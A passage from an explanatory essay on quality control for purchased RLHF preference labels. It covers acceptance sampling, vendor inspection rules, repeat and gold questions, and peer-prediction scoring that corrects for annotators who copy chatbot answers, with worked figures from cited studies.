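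Klie and colleagues simulated these methods on two older datasets with known errors, treating a 1% error rate as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. In the first, which marks names in news text, 6.4% of sentences had an error. A single sample required 585 checks, while sequential testing required about 92. In the second, which labels film reviews as positive or negative, the error rate was 2%, between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, and sequential testing saved less, requiring 462 checks instead of 682. Under a looser standard, sequential testing with no limit on the number of checks averaged 620 on the film reviews, about twice as many as the single sample. With a limit, it averaged 155.

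These methods suit comparisons better than many physical products because an expert can check a comparison in minutes. *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that double sampling is impractical for food tests whose results take days. If several experts work at once, they can update the ratio after every ten or twenty labels and still save most of the work.

### Using the vendor's record

A buyer that receives a series of lots can also inspect good vendors less and bad ones more. The Department of Defense's 1989 edition of the military standard has exact rules for switching:

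- Inspection becomes tighter when the buyer rejects two lots out of five or fewer in a row.
- It returns to normal after five consecutive acceptances.
- It can become lighter after ten acceptances with few defects, if production is steady.
- It stops altogether if the buyer rejects five lots under tightened inspection, and resumes only when the supplier has corrected the problem.

Tightened inspection often uses the same sample with a lower limit. If the limit in the 200-check plan falls from five defects to three, a vendor with 2% defects passes 43% of the time instead of 79%. A vendor with 1% defects also fails more often, passing 86% of the time, but it should not often be under tightened inspection. Schilling, a quality-control statistician whom NIST quotes, argued that a scheme of several plans can do more to improve quality than a single plan.

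A six-week labeling contract with weekly deliveries is too short for most of this. With only six lots, the vendor can't reach ten acceptances. A vendor with a 2% defect rate has only a 29% chance of triggering tightened inspection in time for the last lot. A buyer could carry the vendor's record over from one contract to the next, but this makes sense only if similar people are doing similar work.

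Skip-lot inspection, which Dodge introduced in 1955, lets a buyer accept some lots unchecked once the supplier has a good record (*Skip-Lot Sampling*, 1990). The 2026 ISO standard adds rules for it, including how suppliers qualify and how the buyer picks lots at random. Checking only half the lots halves the cost, but it also halves the chance of catching a sudden collapse in quality. The 200-check plan rejects a 5% lot 94% of the time, but only 47% of the time if the buyer flips a coin to decide whether to inspect.

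I would therefore be slow to skip lots of labels. 

### What happens to a rejected lot?

Rejecting a lot achieves little if the vendor can resubmit it unchanged, because a new sample may pass. A lot with 3% defects passes the 200-check plan 44% of the time on the first attempt, 69% within two attempts and 83% within three. Under the 1963 standard, suppliers may resubmit a lot only after they have re-examined every item and removed or corrected the defective ones.

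Dodge and Romig's own tables often assumed that somebody would inspect the whole of each rejected lot and replace every defect. The average defect rate after inspection is then

average outgoing quality = P(accept) × p × (N − n) / N

where N is the size of the lot. This has a maximum, because very bad lots nearly always fail and get corrected. For the 10,000-comparison plan, the maximum is about 1.6%, however bad the vendor is. But this guarantee can be very expensive. If the vendor's defect rate is 1%, the average amount of checking is 357 labels per lot, and at 3% it is about 5,660. The contract needs to settle in advance who pays for that.

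### Deming's objection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in the 1980s that inspection comes too late, because the factory has already made the defective part and throwing it away doesn't fix the process that will make the next one. A label buyer who rejects the third weekly lot of a six-week contract also loses a week.

Deming also had an argument against inspecting samples. Suppose an expert charges $20 to check a label, and a defective label that gets through does $400 of damage. If p is the probability that a label is defective, leaving it unchecked costs p × $400 on average, so checking is worthwhile only if p is above 20 / 400, or 5%. If the defect rate is stable, this calculation is the same for every label, so the buyer should check none of them when the rate is below 5% and all of them when it is above. Checking only a sample is never the cheapest choice, because finding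 that some labels are good gives the buyer no information about the others.

The all-or-none rule is correct if its assumptions hold, but a labeling vendor's defect rate is neither known nor stable. At Scale AI, by one former manager's account, 800 spammers arrived at once in a single group. If nine of ten 10,000-label lots have 1% defects and the tenth has 10%, the average is 1.9%, so under the rule the buyer would check nothing. Checking 200 labels from each lot would cost $40,000 in total and almost certainly identify the tenth lot, whose 1,000 defective labels would have caused $400,000 of damage.

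Deming preferred to improve the process, which requires some control over it. In the early 1980s Ford bought so many parts that it could demand proof from its suppliers that their production was under statistical control. *Attribute Sampling Plans* points out that a small manufacturer can't make such demands, but it can still send bad lots back, which gives suppliers a reason to improve. A small AI developer is in much the same position and may have no alternative to sampling. The few large developers that account for most of the spending on labels are more like Ford, so Deming's criticism applies more strongly to them. If they only sample finished labels, they are not using all of their bargaining power.

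### Assumptions that preference data break

The biggest difficulty is recognizing a defect. If an expert recognizes only one in ten of the labels that annotators copied from a chatbot, detecting a 1% rate of copying takes 2,995 checks instead of 299. If the expert recognizes none, no sample is large enough. An expert can just as easily mistake good labels for defects. One who disagrees with 20% of careful labels will find about 40 apparent defects in a sample of 200, and every lot will fail.

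The mathematics also requires the buyer to draw the sample at random. A vendor's own report on 200 labels is much weaker evidence, since the vendor may have chosen them from its best annotators. The buyer can also bias the sample, for example by checking the first 200 rows of a file sorted by annotator.

Choosing a few annotators and checking several labels from each is convenient but risky. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* assumes that defects occur independently, but a bad annotator produces a cluster of them. Suppose 5% of annotators do entirely defective work and the rest do none. A buyer who checks a random sample of 200 labels will accept the lot 6% of the time. If the buyer instead picks 20 annotators and checks ten labels from each, it has a 36% chance of picking no bad annotators and accepting the lot.

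Finally, the vendor must not be able to predict which labels the buyer will check, because annotators may well take more care with those. The buyer can largely prevent this by waiting until the whole lot has arrived before drawing random numbers to choose the sample. Gaps in the buyer's expertise are harder to hide. If its experts can check only English, and 4,000 of the 10,000 comparisons are in other languages, the vendor could put all 500 defective labels among those 4,000 and pass every time. Someone who tampers with labels can also avoid detection by changing very few. If the lot contains 20 false labels, a random sample of 200 will miss all of them about two times in three.

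## How can labels be checked when there is no right answer?

If careful people disagree about a comparison, nobody can mark any one label right or wrong. But over many labels, an annotator who guesses will agree less often than a careful one with other people, with their own earlier choices, and with answers that almost everyone accepts. A buyer can measure the first with expert relabeling, the second with repeat questions, and the third with gold questions.

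### Careful or guessing

In the model by Liu and colleagues, an annotator judges a share η of the items carefully and guesses the rest by coin flip. At η = 0.8, the annotator guesses on one item in five. The buyer can't observe η, but it can compare each choice with a second choice on the same item and count how often they match. A guess matches half the time, no matter who made that second choice.

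When an expert makes the second choice, the result depends on how far annotator and expert share clear preferences. For one item, let p be the share of careful people who would choose answer A, and q the chance that the expert chooses it. The measure c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½) over all items. It is 1 if everyone always makes the same choice, 0 if every item is a toss-up, and negative if the expert tends to like what careful annotators reject. A careful choice matches the expert's with probability (1 + c)/2, so overall

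agreement with expert = η × (1 + c)/2 + (1 − η) × 1/2 = (1 + cη)/2

When the same annotator makes the second choice, the result depends on how consistent careful people are. Let d be a measure of their inconsistency, such that a careful person contradicts their earlier choice with probability d/2. Then

agreement on repeats = η × (1 − d/2) + (1 − η) × 1/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − d)/2

Suppose a buyer wants to tell a fully careful annotator (η = 1) from one who guesses on a fifth of the items (η = 0.8), with a 5% risk of failing the first and a 5% risk of passing the second. If the two agreement rates are a and b, the number of items needed is about

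n = [1.645 × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

| Test | Agreement if η = 1 | Agreement if η = 0.8 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert relabeling, c = 0.4 | 70% | 66% | about 1,470 |
| Repeat questions, d = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | about 107 |

At ten minutes per item, that takes 245 hours of an expert's time or 18 hours of the annotator's. Catching someone who guesses on every item is much easier, requiring about 62 expert checks or 11 repeats.

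A 5% risk of error may still be too high to justify dismissing people. If 100 of a vendor's 1,000 annotators guess on a fifth of their items and the other 900 are fully careful, the test will flag 95 of the careless annotators and 45 of the careful ones. About a third of the annotators it flags will therefore be careful ones.

### Expert relabeling

A c of 0.4 is realistic. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared AI-written research reports, with three experts on each comparison. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time over 5,651 comparisons, which gives a c of about 0.43 if they were all careful. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.35 on the arts to 0.50 on law. If c were equal to those values, the buyer would need about 2,010 expert checks per annotator for the arts and about 850 for law.

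The 100 to 500 checks that Liu and colleagues estimated for PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback would be enough only for an inspector who knows the true preference shares and gives more weight to the clear cases. An expert who just counts matches will need more. The estimates also depend on where the preference shares came from. HelpSteer's came directly from human ratings, UltraFeedback's from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF's from a reward model.

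A buyer can get part of the perfect inspector's advantage by checking only clear items. If 95% of careful people would choose the same answer on each item checked, and the expert has a 95% chance of choosing it too, c rises to 0.81 and the buyer needs about 190 checks instead of 1,470.

Expert relabeling can also make a careful annotator with unusual tastes look careless. An annotator who reads everything but shares fewer preferences with the expert, so that c is 0.3, will agree with the expert 65% of the time, slightly less than the 66% for someone with ordinary tastes who guesses on a fifth of the items. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), most disagreement came from annotators' stable personal tendencies, and certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed with each other. A buyer could reduce this problem by using several experts with different tastes,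 or by first measuring how often the expert agrees with annotators the buyer already trusts.

Relabeling works better for judging a whole team than for judging individual annotators. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favor their own answers, a more experienced team relabeled a random 210 items that in-house annotators had rated. The two teams agreed 91% of the time on average, and at least 84% of the time on each quality they rated. With 210 items, the margin of error on the average is about four percentage points. But if 20 people had done the original rating, only about ten items from each person would have been checked.

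### Repeat questions

Repeating questions avoids differences of taste, because each annotator's answers are compared only with their own earlier ones. Liu and colleagues simulated this test 10,000 times for each setting and compared the results with the best that any expert could achieve. Repeats did better over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was largest for PKU-SafeRLHF, where most comparisons are close calls, so an expert's opinion provides little information.

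The formula for repeats may call for more of them than necessary. It is exact if the annotator guesses on the same items both times, for example because they always skip long answers. If they instead guess on random items each time, a repeat matches reliably only when they were careful both times. At η = 0.8 and d = 0.1, agreement then falls to 79% instead of 86%, and about 40 repeats are enough.

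But the case for repeats depends on careful people being consistent. The buyer learns more per item from repeats than from an expert only if 1 − d is greater than c. Liu and colleagues didn't measure d. They assume 0.02 in their main calculations, with alternatives up to 0.20, and argue that d should be small because a committed annotator ought to have stable preferences.

Measurements suggest that d can be much larger. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 68% of their choices. If they were all careful both times, d was 0.64. Agreement would then be 68% for a careful annotator and 64.4% for one who guesses on a fifth of the items, and the buyer would need about 1,870 repeats to tell them apart. That is more than the 1,470 expert checks, and more labels than many annotators produce in a week.

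This estimate of d is probably too high, because participants could also answer "about the same", and moving from a slight preference to a tie apparently counted as inconsistent. With only 75 comparisons, the true consistency rate could be as high as 78%. Even at that rate, a buyer would need about 640 repeats, six times as many as at d = 0.1.

Other studies also find that attentive people change their minds. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. They gave the top score in 46 of 48 judgments where the answers were identical, so they were clearly paying attention. When they saw other pairs again after a long delay, they repeated their exact overall rating only 16 times out of 24, although the average change was a third of a point. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) note a similar problem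 in machine translation, where judges who saw the same two translations twice showed low agreement with themselves.

Underestimating d can make a good workforce look bad. Suppose a buyer assumes d is 0.1 when it is actually 0.3. Fully careful annotators will repeat 85% of their choices, and the buyer will conclude that they guessed on 22% of the items. The buyer can avoid this by having a few trusted people label and relabel similar items under observation, and using their consistency as the standard.

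The buyer also has to order repeats, items that the same annotator rates more than once, in advance. The more widely used preference datasets don't contain them, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines PRISM, a dataset of chatbot answers scored from 1 to 100 that happens to include some repeats. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

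Some of these annotators may have been careless, but Ghafouri and colleagues also found inconsistency among people who passed attention checks. They argue that people often have no opinion until somebody asks for one. It is hard to say what a greeting should score out of 100, so an annotator who has to give a number will make one up. In that case, the buyer should drop the question or let people say they have no preference, because replacing the annotator won't help.

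Removing inconsistent annotators can also change which opinions the model learns. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, the less consistent half of them gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing these people produced a better reward model. A buyer that filters annotators this way should compare the majority verdicts before and after.

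### Consistent and wrong

An annotator who follows a fixed rule, such as always choosing the longer answer, will pass a consistency test. They will match their own choices on every repeat, which a careful person can't do. Expert relabeling can catch this. If the expert prefers the longer answer 60% of the time, this annotator will agree with the expert on 60% of items, compared with 70% for a careful annotator. The buyer then needs about 240 checks to tell the two apart.

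Always choosing the first answer is another fixed rule, but the buyer can catch it by reversing the order of the answers when an item is repeated. The annotator's consistency score then drops from 100% to zero. Reversing the order also makes it harder for annotators to recognize an item and click the same button as before.

Copying from an AI is harder to catch. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small AI models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average of nine people's scores at only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is perfect. An annotator who copied either model would look extremely reliable when scoring the same answers again. Stronger models agree with people more often, so someone who copies one may also pass the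 expert's test.

Very high consistency could be a warning sign. If trusted people repeat 80% of their choices on similar items, an annotator who repeats 104 of 107 deserves a closer look. This isn't proof of a problem, since firm opinions or a good memory can also make someone consistent.

Repeating items also fails to reveal honest misunderstandings. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may apply their own meaning with perfect consistency. To detect these differences, the buyer has to ask annotators how they understood the instructions, or compare their choices on items where the meanings lead to different answers.

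### Choosing gold questions

Checking annotators with gold questions can take even fewer items than checking them with repeats. If careful annotators always get gold questions right, someone who guesses on a fifth of the items will get 90% right, and 29 questions are enough to tell the guesser from a careful annotator with the same 5% risks. If careful annotators get 3% of the questions wrong, the buyer needs about 77.

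Comparisons with a known answer are hard to find. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a reward model to select them. If the model's scores imply a probability P that people prefer answer A, the certainty of the comparison is 2 × |P − ½|, which is 0 when people are equally likely to prefer either answer and 1 when their preference is certain. For example, if one answer scores two points higher than the other, the certainty is 0.76. The buyer ranks all comparisons by certainty and takes the top few dozen to about a hundred.

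Liu, Cai and colleagues tested the idea by running a reward model from Skywork on six public preference datasets. On most of the datasets, the model matched the existing label more than 90% of the time among the 10% of items where its confidence was highest.

Some gold answers could still be wrong. If one in 20 were, 64% of 20-question sets would contain at least one wrong answer, and a buyer that required a perfect score would fail careful people for answering correctly. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore suggest that human experts check the reward model's picks before the buyer uses them.

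Experts should look for shared biases as well as mistakes. If the reward model scores long answers higher, its most confident picks will mostly be the longer answers, and an annotator who always chooses the longer answer will do well on gold questions drawn from those picks. A buyer can fix this by making sure the shorter answer is right in about half of the gold questions.

### The Prolific experiment

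Liu, Cai and colleagues then tried gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine were gold questions, and participants earned a bonus for getting both right.

For 45 people, the two gold questions were ordinary-looking items on which a reward model's confidence exceeded 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two items with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. The researchers then compared performance on the other seven questions between people who passed and people who failed.

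| Gold questions | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions are better at identifying good annotators. This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to show it. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, and with 45 people per version and seven scored questions each, the standard error of that difference is at least five points. There is stronger evidence that people who failed the ordinary-looking questions also did worse on the rest.

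Instructed questions are a poor test of labeling, because someone can judge the answers well and still fail by missing the instruction. In one such question, a user wants to make a former partner feel bad. The first answer advises against it, and the second explains how to do it. The task was to choose the safer answer, but an added line told participants to select the second.

The other seven questions were easy too, because the researchers kept only questions on which a reward model gave the labeled answer a probability above 90%. So the experiment shows that people who miss easy questions tend to miss other easy questions, but not how well they judge close calls.

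### When annotators recognize the test

Gold questions stop working if annotators know which ones they are. Good gold questions are expensive, so buyers reuse them, which makes them easy to recognize. Suppose 1,000 annotators each answer 20 gold questions from a set of 50. Each gold question then appears 400 times, while an ordinary comparison may appear three to five times. Annotators who compare notes, or someone who runs dozens of rented accounts, can easily spot the difference.

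Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a system that automatically detects gold questions. Workers install a browser plug-in that sends information about their tasks to a shared server, which flags the questions that are probably gold. The attack still works when the buyer shuffles the questions or generates them by computer.

Workers in the experiment spent more time on the questions that the plug-in flagged, but they did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work improved. People who wanted to do as little as possible might behave differently. In either case, scores on the gold questions would no longer show the buyer how good the rest of the work was.

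Repeats are less vulnerable to this kind of collusion, because each annotator can get a different set and there is no common list to share. But an annotator who keeps a record of their own choices can still defeat this check.

Buyers can also stop hiding the gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* studied tasks such as marking objects in images, where workers can choose how much effort to put in. Openly testing workers both before they started and regularly afterwards maintained quality significantly better than doing only one. Adding warnings and bonuses helped further. Visible gold questions can teach annotators what the buyer wants and remind them that their work is being checked, but they don't show how annotators work when they think nobody is checking.

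Regular testing also helps catch drift in annotators' labels over time. A buyer that uses all its gold questions in the first week won't notice if standards slip in the fifth. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such drift as a common source of error and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

### Attention is not judgment

A more basic weakness of easy gold questions is that they can miss annotators who skim. In the careful-or-guessing model, careless annotators choose at random, but real ones may read just enough to see that one answer is dangerous or off-topic. They can then do very well on gold questions while contributing little on the comparisons that need thought. Liu, Cai and colleagues want gold questions to have answers that are certain and also to resemble the rest of the data. These aims conflict, because the items with the most certain answers are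 by definition not typical.

*HREF* (2024), a test of how well AI models follow instructions, used annotators who were native English speakers with university degrees. Each had to label at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly before starting. On ordinary pairs, where they could also declare a tie, they agreed with one another only about 67% of the time. Much of this disagreement was probably legitimate, but a buyer can't tell how much from the entry test.

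Many careless people also pass such a test. Someone who guesses on every item has only a 1% chance of getting at least nine of ten right, but someone who guesses on half of the items passes 24% of the time, and someone who guesses on a fifth passes 74% of the time.

Harder gold questions could test annotators' judgment, but the buyer has to be sure of the answers, and on matters of taste it can supply only its own opinion. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers validate labels in very different ways, including checking them against the designers' own "gold labels", and often don't explain their choices. Gold labels make sense if the annotators' job is to apply the developer's standards, but if the developer wants to learn what other people think, screening out annotators who disagree with those labels would remove the people who could tell it something new.

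Hard questions of fact are safer. A buyer could have a chemist take a correct answer and plant one realistic mistake in a copy, such as a wrong unit or a reaction that doesn't occur. If chemists choose the correct version 95% of the time and everyone else can only guess, a test of 11 such questions with a passing score of nine is enough to tell them apart. This checks for the expertise the buyer paid for, which neither repeats nor easy gold questions can do. Passing doesn't prove that the annotator is a chemist, because a good chatbot may find the planted mistake too.

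## Can annotators be checked against one another?

Many buyers already pay several people to judge each item, so they can compare annotators' choices at no extra cost, whereas expert relabeling, repeat questions and gold questions all cost extra. Peer prediction scores annotators by how their answers relate to those of others, without needing an expert or a known right answer. A recent version can also detect some labels that annotators copied from an AI, which expert relabeling mostly can't.

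### Why not simply count agreement?

Paying annotators for matching each other discourages them from reporting anything unusual. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced peer prediction to solve this problem. Its example is a customer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. The customer expects the next one to be satisfied, so paying for agreement gives them a reason to hide the complaint.

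In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. People like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. Someone who disliked the product should still expect a 54% chance that the next person will like it, so they would match that person's answer more often by claiming to have liked it.

Miller and colleagues instead treat each report as a forecast. "I liked it" implies a 71% chance that the next person will like it too, while "I disliked it" implies 54%. The score is the logarithm of the forecast probability of the next person's report. Someone who disliked the product can expect a score of −0.69 for saying so and −0.75 for lying, so honesty has the higher expected score if the next person is honest.

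Whoever runs this method must know all these probabilities in advance, and people can score higher by colluding. If everyone claims to like every product without trying any, each person scores −0.34, compared with an average of about −0.63 when everyone is honest.

### Same item, different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, largely overcame both weaknesses for questions with two possible answers. Their method uses several items per person. An annotator gains by agreeing with a peer on the same item and loses when their answer to one item matches the peer's answer to a different one:

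score = agreement on shared items − agreement on unrelated items

Two annotators who always choose the first answer agree everywhere, so they score zero. Annotators who choose at random also score zero on average. Annotators must not know which items the buyer will use for which part of the formula.

Suppose each comparison has a better answer, which is equally likely to appear first or second. Honest annotators each pick it 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree on a shared item when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Their labels on two unrelated items match 50% of the time, so their score is the difference, 0.18.

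With the same 5% risks of error as in the earlier tests, the buyer needs about 78 shared labels to tell an honest annotator from one who guesses on every item. An annotator who guesses on only a fifth of the items scores 0.144, and detecting them takes about 1,870 labels.

Scales with more than two steps need a further change. When one person rates an essay 1 out of 5, a peer will often rate it 2. Both can raise their scores by reporting 1 whenever they think the essay deserves a 1 or a 2, which makes the ratings less informative. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues examined 325,523 assessments that students gave one another in 17 online courses (*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, 2016). The simple formula prevented this trick from raising scores on only about a third of the questions with three options, and on none with more.

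The Correlated Agreement method counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than chance would predict. A 1 and a 2 then count as a match, so annotators gain nothing by giving the same rating for both. A buyer using a six-step scale like HelpSteer3's would need this method.

### Why copiers can outscore honest annotators

Two annotators who copy the same AI agree on every shared item and on half of the unrelated ones, so they score 0.5, nearly three times an honest pair's score. The AI doesn't have to be good, as long as it gives both of them the same answers.

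If the AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of people's, a copier paired with an honest annotator scores 0.18, the same as an honest annotator would in that pairing. Copying therefore doesn't lower a copier's score when it is rare, and it raises that score as more people copy. If a fifth of the workforce copies, copiers average 0.244 while honest annotators still average 0.18, so a buyer who dismissed the lowest scorers would tend to keep the copiers.

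Always choosing the longer answer has the same effect, even if annotators don't conspire, because the scores can't distinguish agreement about length from agreement about quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no formula can guarantee that honest work pays best when annotators can see some easy feature of the items, the scores depend only on their reports, and the buyer doesn't know in advance how careful judgments are distributed.

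### Correcting for the AI's answers

The buyer can get around this result by using its own information. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), the buyer asks an AI to judge the same items. The buyer then calculates the score as before, but compares each item only with others on which the AI gave the same answer.

Suppose the buyer's AI in the example is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the buyer looks only at items where the AI chose the first answer. An honest annotator chooses the first answer on 68% of these items. Two honest annotators still agree on 68% of shared items, but they now agree on 56.48% of unrelated ones (0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32), so their score is about 0.115 (0.68 − 0.5648).

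Two people who copied that AI both chose the first answer on all of these items. They agree on 100% of both shared and unrelated items, so they score zero. A copier paired with an honest annotator also scores zero.

| Pair | Score without the correction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest annotators | 0.18 | 0.115 |
| One honest, one copying the buyer's AI | 0.18 | 0 |
| Two copying the buyer's AI | 0.50 | 0 |

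The correction measures whether people agree with one another in ways that the AI's answers can't explain, so it doesn't punish them for agreeing with the AI. The same approach should work for other shortcuts that the buyer can observe. For instance, if the buyer compared only items where the longer answer came first, someone who always chooses the longer answer would score zero.

With the usual 5% risks of error, telling an honest annotator from someone who copies everything takes about 170 items that both the annotator and an honest peer have labeled. Someone who copies half the items scores 0.058 when paired with an honest annotator, and detecting that takes about 680 shared items. HelpSteer3's annotators averaged a few dozen labels at most, so a buyer of such data could use the scores to compare teams or vendors but not to dismiss individuals.

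### How well does the correction work on real data?

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. One has 3,459 social media comments, which five workers each labeled as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other has 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. Two ordinary annotators and two experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale, with about 180 items per annotator.

Nobody knows which of the original annotators cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the annotators copied an AI, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the most common label nine times out of ten. The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen original annotator outscored a randomly chosen cheater. This measure is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

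The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each annotator's error rates until the estimates stabilize.

| AI that cheaters copied | Peer prediction without the correction | Dawid–Skene | Peer prediction with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemma | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
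| Phi | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The correction helps most against GPT-4, the strongest of the five models. Against the other four, the 1979 method does at least as well, probably because a weak model's choices differ so much from people's that its copiers look like bad annotators. GPT-4's choices were closer to people's, which makes the copying harder to detect with older methods. In the worst tenth of the simulated workforces with GPT-4 copiers, the uncorrected method scored 0.43 or less, so it ranked cheaters above honest people. The corrected method's figure was 0.77.

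On the social media comments, the correction barely helped against GPT-4 copiers, raising the result from 0.84 to 0.85 for hatefulness and from 0.89 to 0.91 for toxicity.

A result of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing annotators on the score alone. If the scores of honest annotators and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of honest annotators will catch about 43% of cheaters. If a tenth of the workforce cheats, about half of the people the buyer flags will be honest. A low score is a reason to look at the session records or ask for a second test.

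The buyer needs to run its AI on only some of the items. In nearly all the tests, half the items were enough to beat the uncorrected method, and sometimes a fifth was.

### Which copiers would escape?

The correction works best when the buyer tests the same AI that the annotators used. Suppose the annotators copied a different AI, which is also right 80% of the time but makes independent errors. Two copiers would still agree on every shared item but on only 56.48% of unrelated items, so they would score 0.435, nearly four times as much as an honest pair.

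Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score separately for each AI model that annotators might plausibly use, then taking the lowest. Honest annotators should score reasonably well every time, while a copier should score badly at least once. The method remained the most robust when simulated cheaters chose at random between two models and the buyer tested both. They add that copying is less of a concern if every cheater uses a different model, since the cheaters will then look like outliers. This is true of weak models, but someone who copies a good model that nobody else uses may look like a good annotator.

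Even correcting for the AI that copiers used doesn't remove all of the agreement between them, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. After the correction, two separate sets of GPT-4 labels on the comparisons were still about 14% more strongly related than two sets of human labels. The method worked in the simulations because most of the copiers' peers did their own labeling. If most of the workforce copied GPT-4, the copiers could score higher than the annotators who did the work themselves.

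Annotators can also mix their own judgment with the AI's. The correction's guarantee covers people who copy or guess on some items and work honestly on the rest, but not someone who forms an opinion on every item, looks at the AI's answer and then decides for each one which to report. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two people who mix their answers with the AI's this way outscore two honest ones, and conclude that catching such strategies may require substantial checking against trusted answers. They consider this behavior unrealistic for people who want to save effort, but it seems quite natural for comparisons, since an annotator may read both answers, feel unsure and ask a chatbot.

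Better AI also makes the method harder to use, and all five models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier. If the buyer's AI is right 95% of the time instead of 80%, honest annotators in the example score only 0.034, because the AI's answers explain most of their agreement. Distinguishing them from copiers then takes about 1,630 labels instead of 170. If the AI is much better than the annotators, their remaining agreement may be mostly shared mistakes, and annotators who make those mistakes would score higher. The method is therefore more promising for questions of taste, where people's own preferences are the standard, than for chemistry.

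### Collusion between accounts

A person who controls several accounts can make them agree by any rule, even one unrelated to quality, such as choosing the answer whose first letter comes earlier in the alphabet. The buyer can't correct for a rule it hasn't thought of, but it can choose which peers each annotator is compared with. Suppose one operator runs 40 accounts in a team of 50. If the buyer compares annotators only within the team, each of the operator's accounts is compared with another of them about 80% of the time and scores about 0.40. Drawing peers from all 1,000 annotators reduces the share to about 4% and the score to about 0.02.

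Drawing peers from another vendor would be safer still. This won't stop AI copying, because annotators at both vendors can use the same chatbot.

### Minority tastes

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that every item has a right answer that careful people usually find. When people want different things, peer prediction has the same problem with unusual tastes as expert relabeling does. Suppose an annotator prefers short answers and therefore makes the majority's choice on only 60% of items. This annotator agrees with an ordinary annotator 56% of the time and scores 0.06 without the AI correction, the same as someone with ordinary tastes who guesses on two-thirds of the items.

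Paying by score also gives this annotator a reason to report what most people would choose, so the buyer may never find out that anyone prefers short answers.

Comparing annotators who have similar tastes would be fairer. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) mentions a later method that clusters annotators as part of the scoring. But annotators who copy the same AI agree with each other more than people with similar tastes do, so they would form the tightest cluster. A buyer would have to correct for AI answers before forming the clusters.

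*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Answers score well if they are more common than people collectively predicted. If 30% choose answer B when the average prediction was 20%, B scores well even though most people chose A. Honest answers then have the highest expected score, even for people who believe they are in the minority.

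This is a clever way to handle unusual tastes, but it suits an opinion poll better than a labeling contract. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the guarantee requires very many people to answer each question. HelpSteer3 had three to five per comparison. A later version works with small groups, but people can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues add that asking for predictions is cumbersome and that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities. A developer could still use the method for a few contested questions, such as how often a chatbot should refuse a certain kind of request.

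### Newer variants and use in practice

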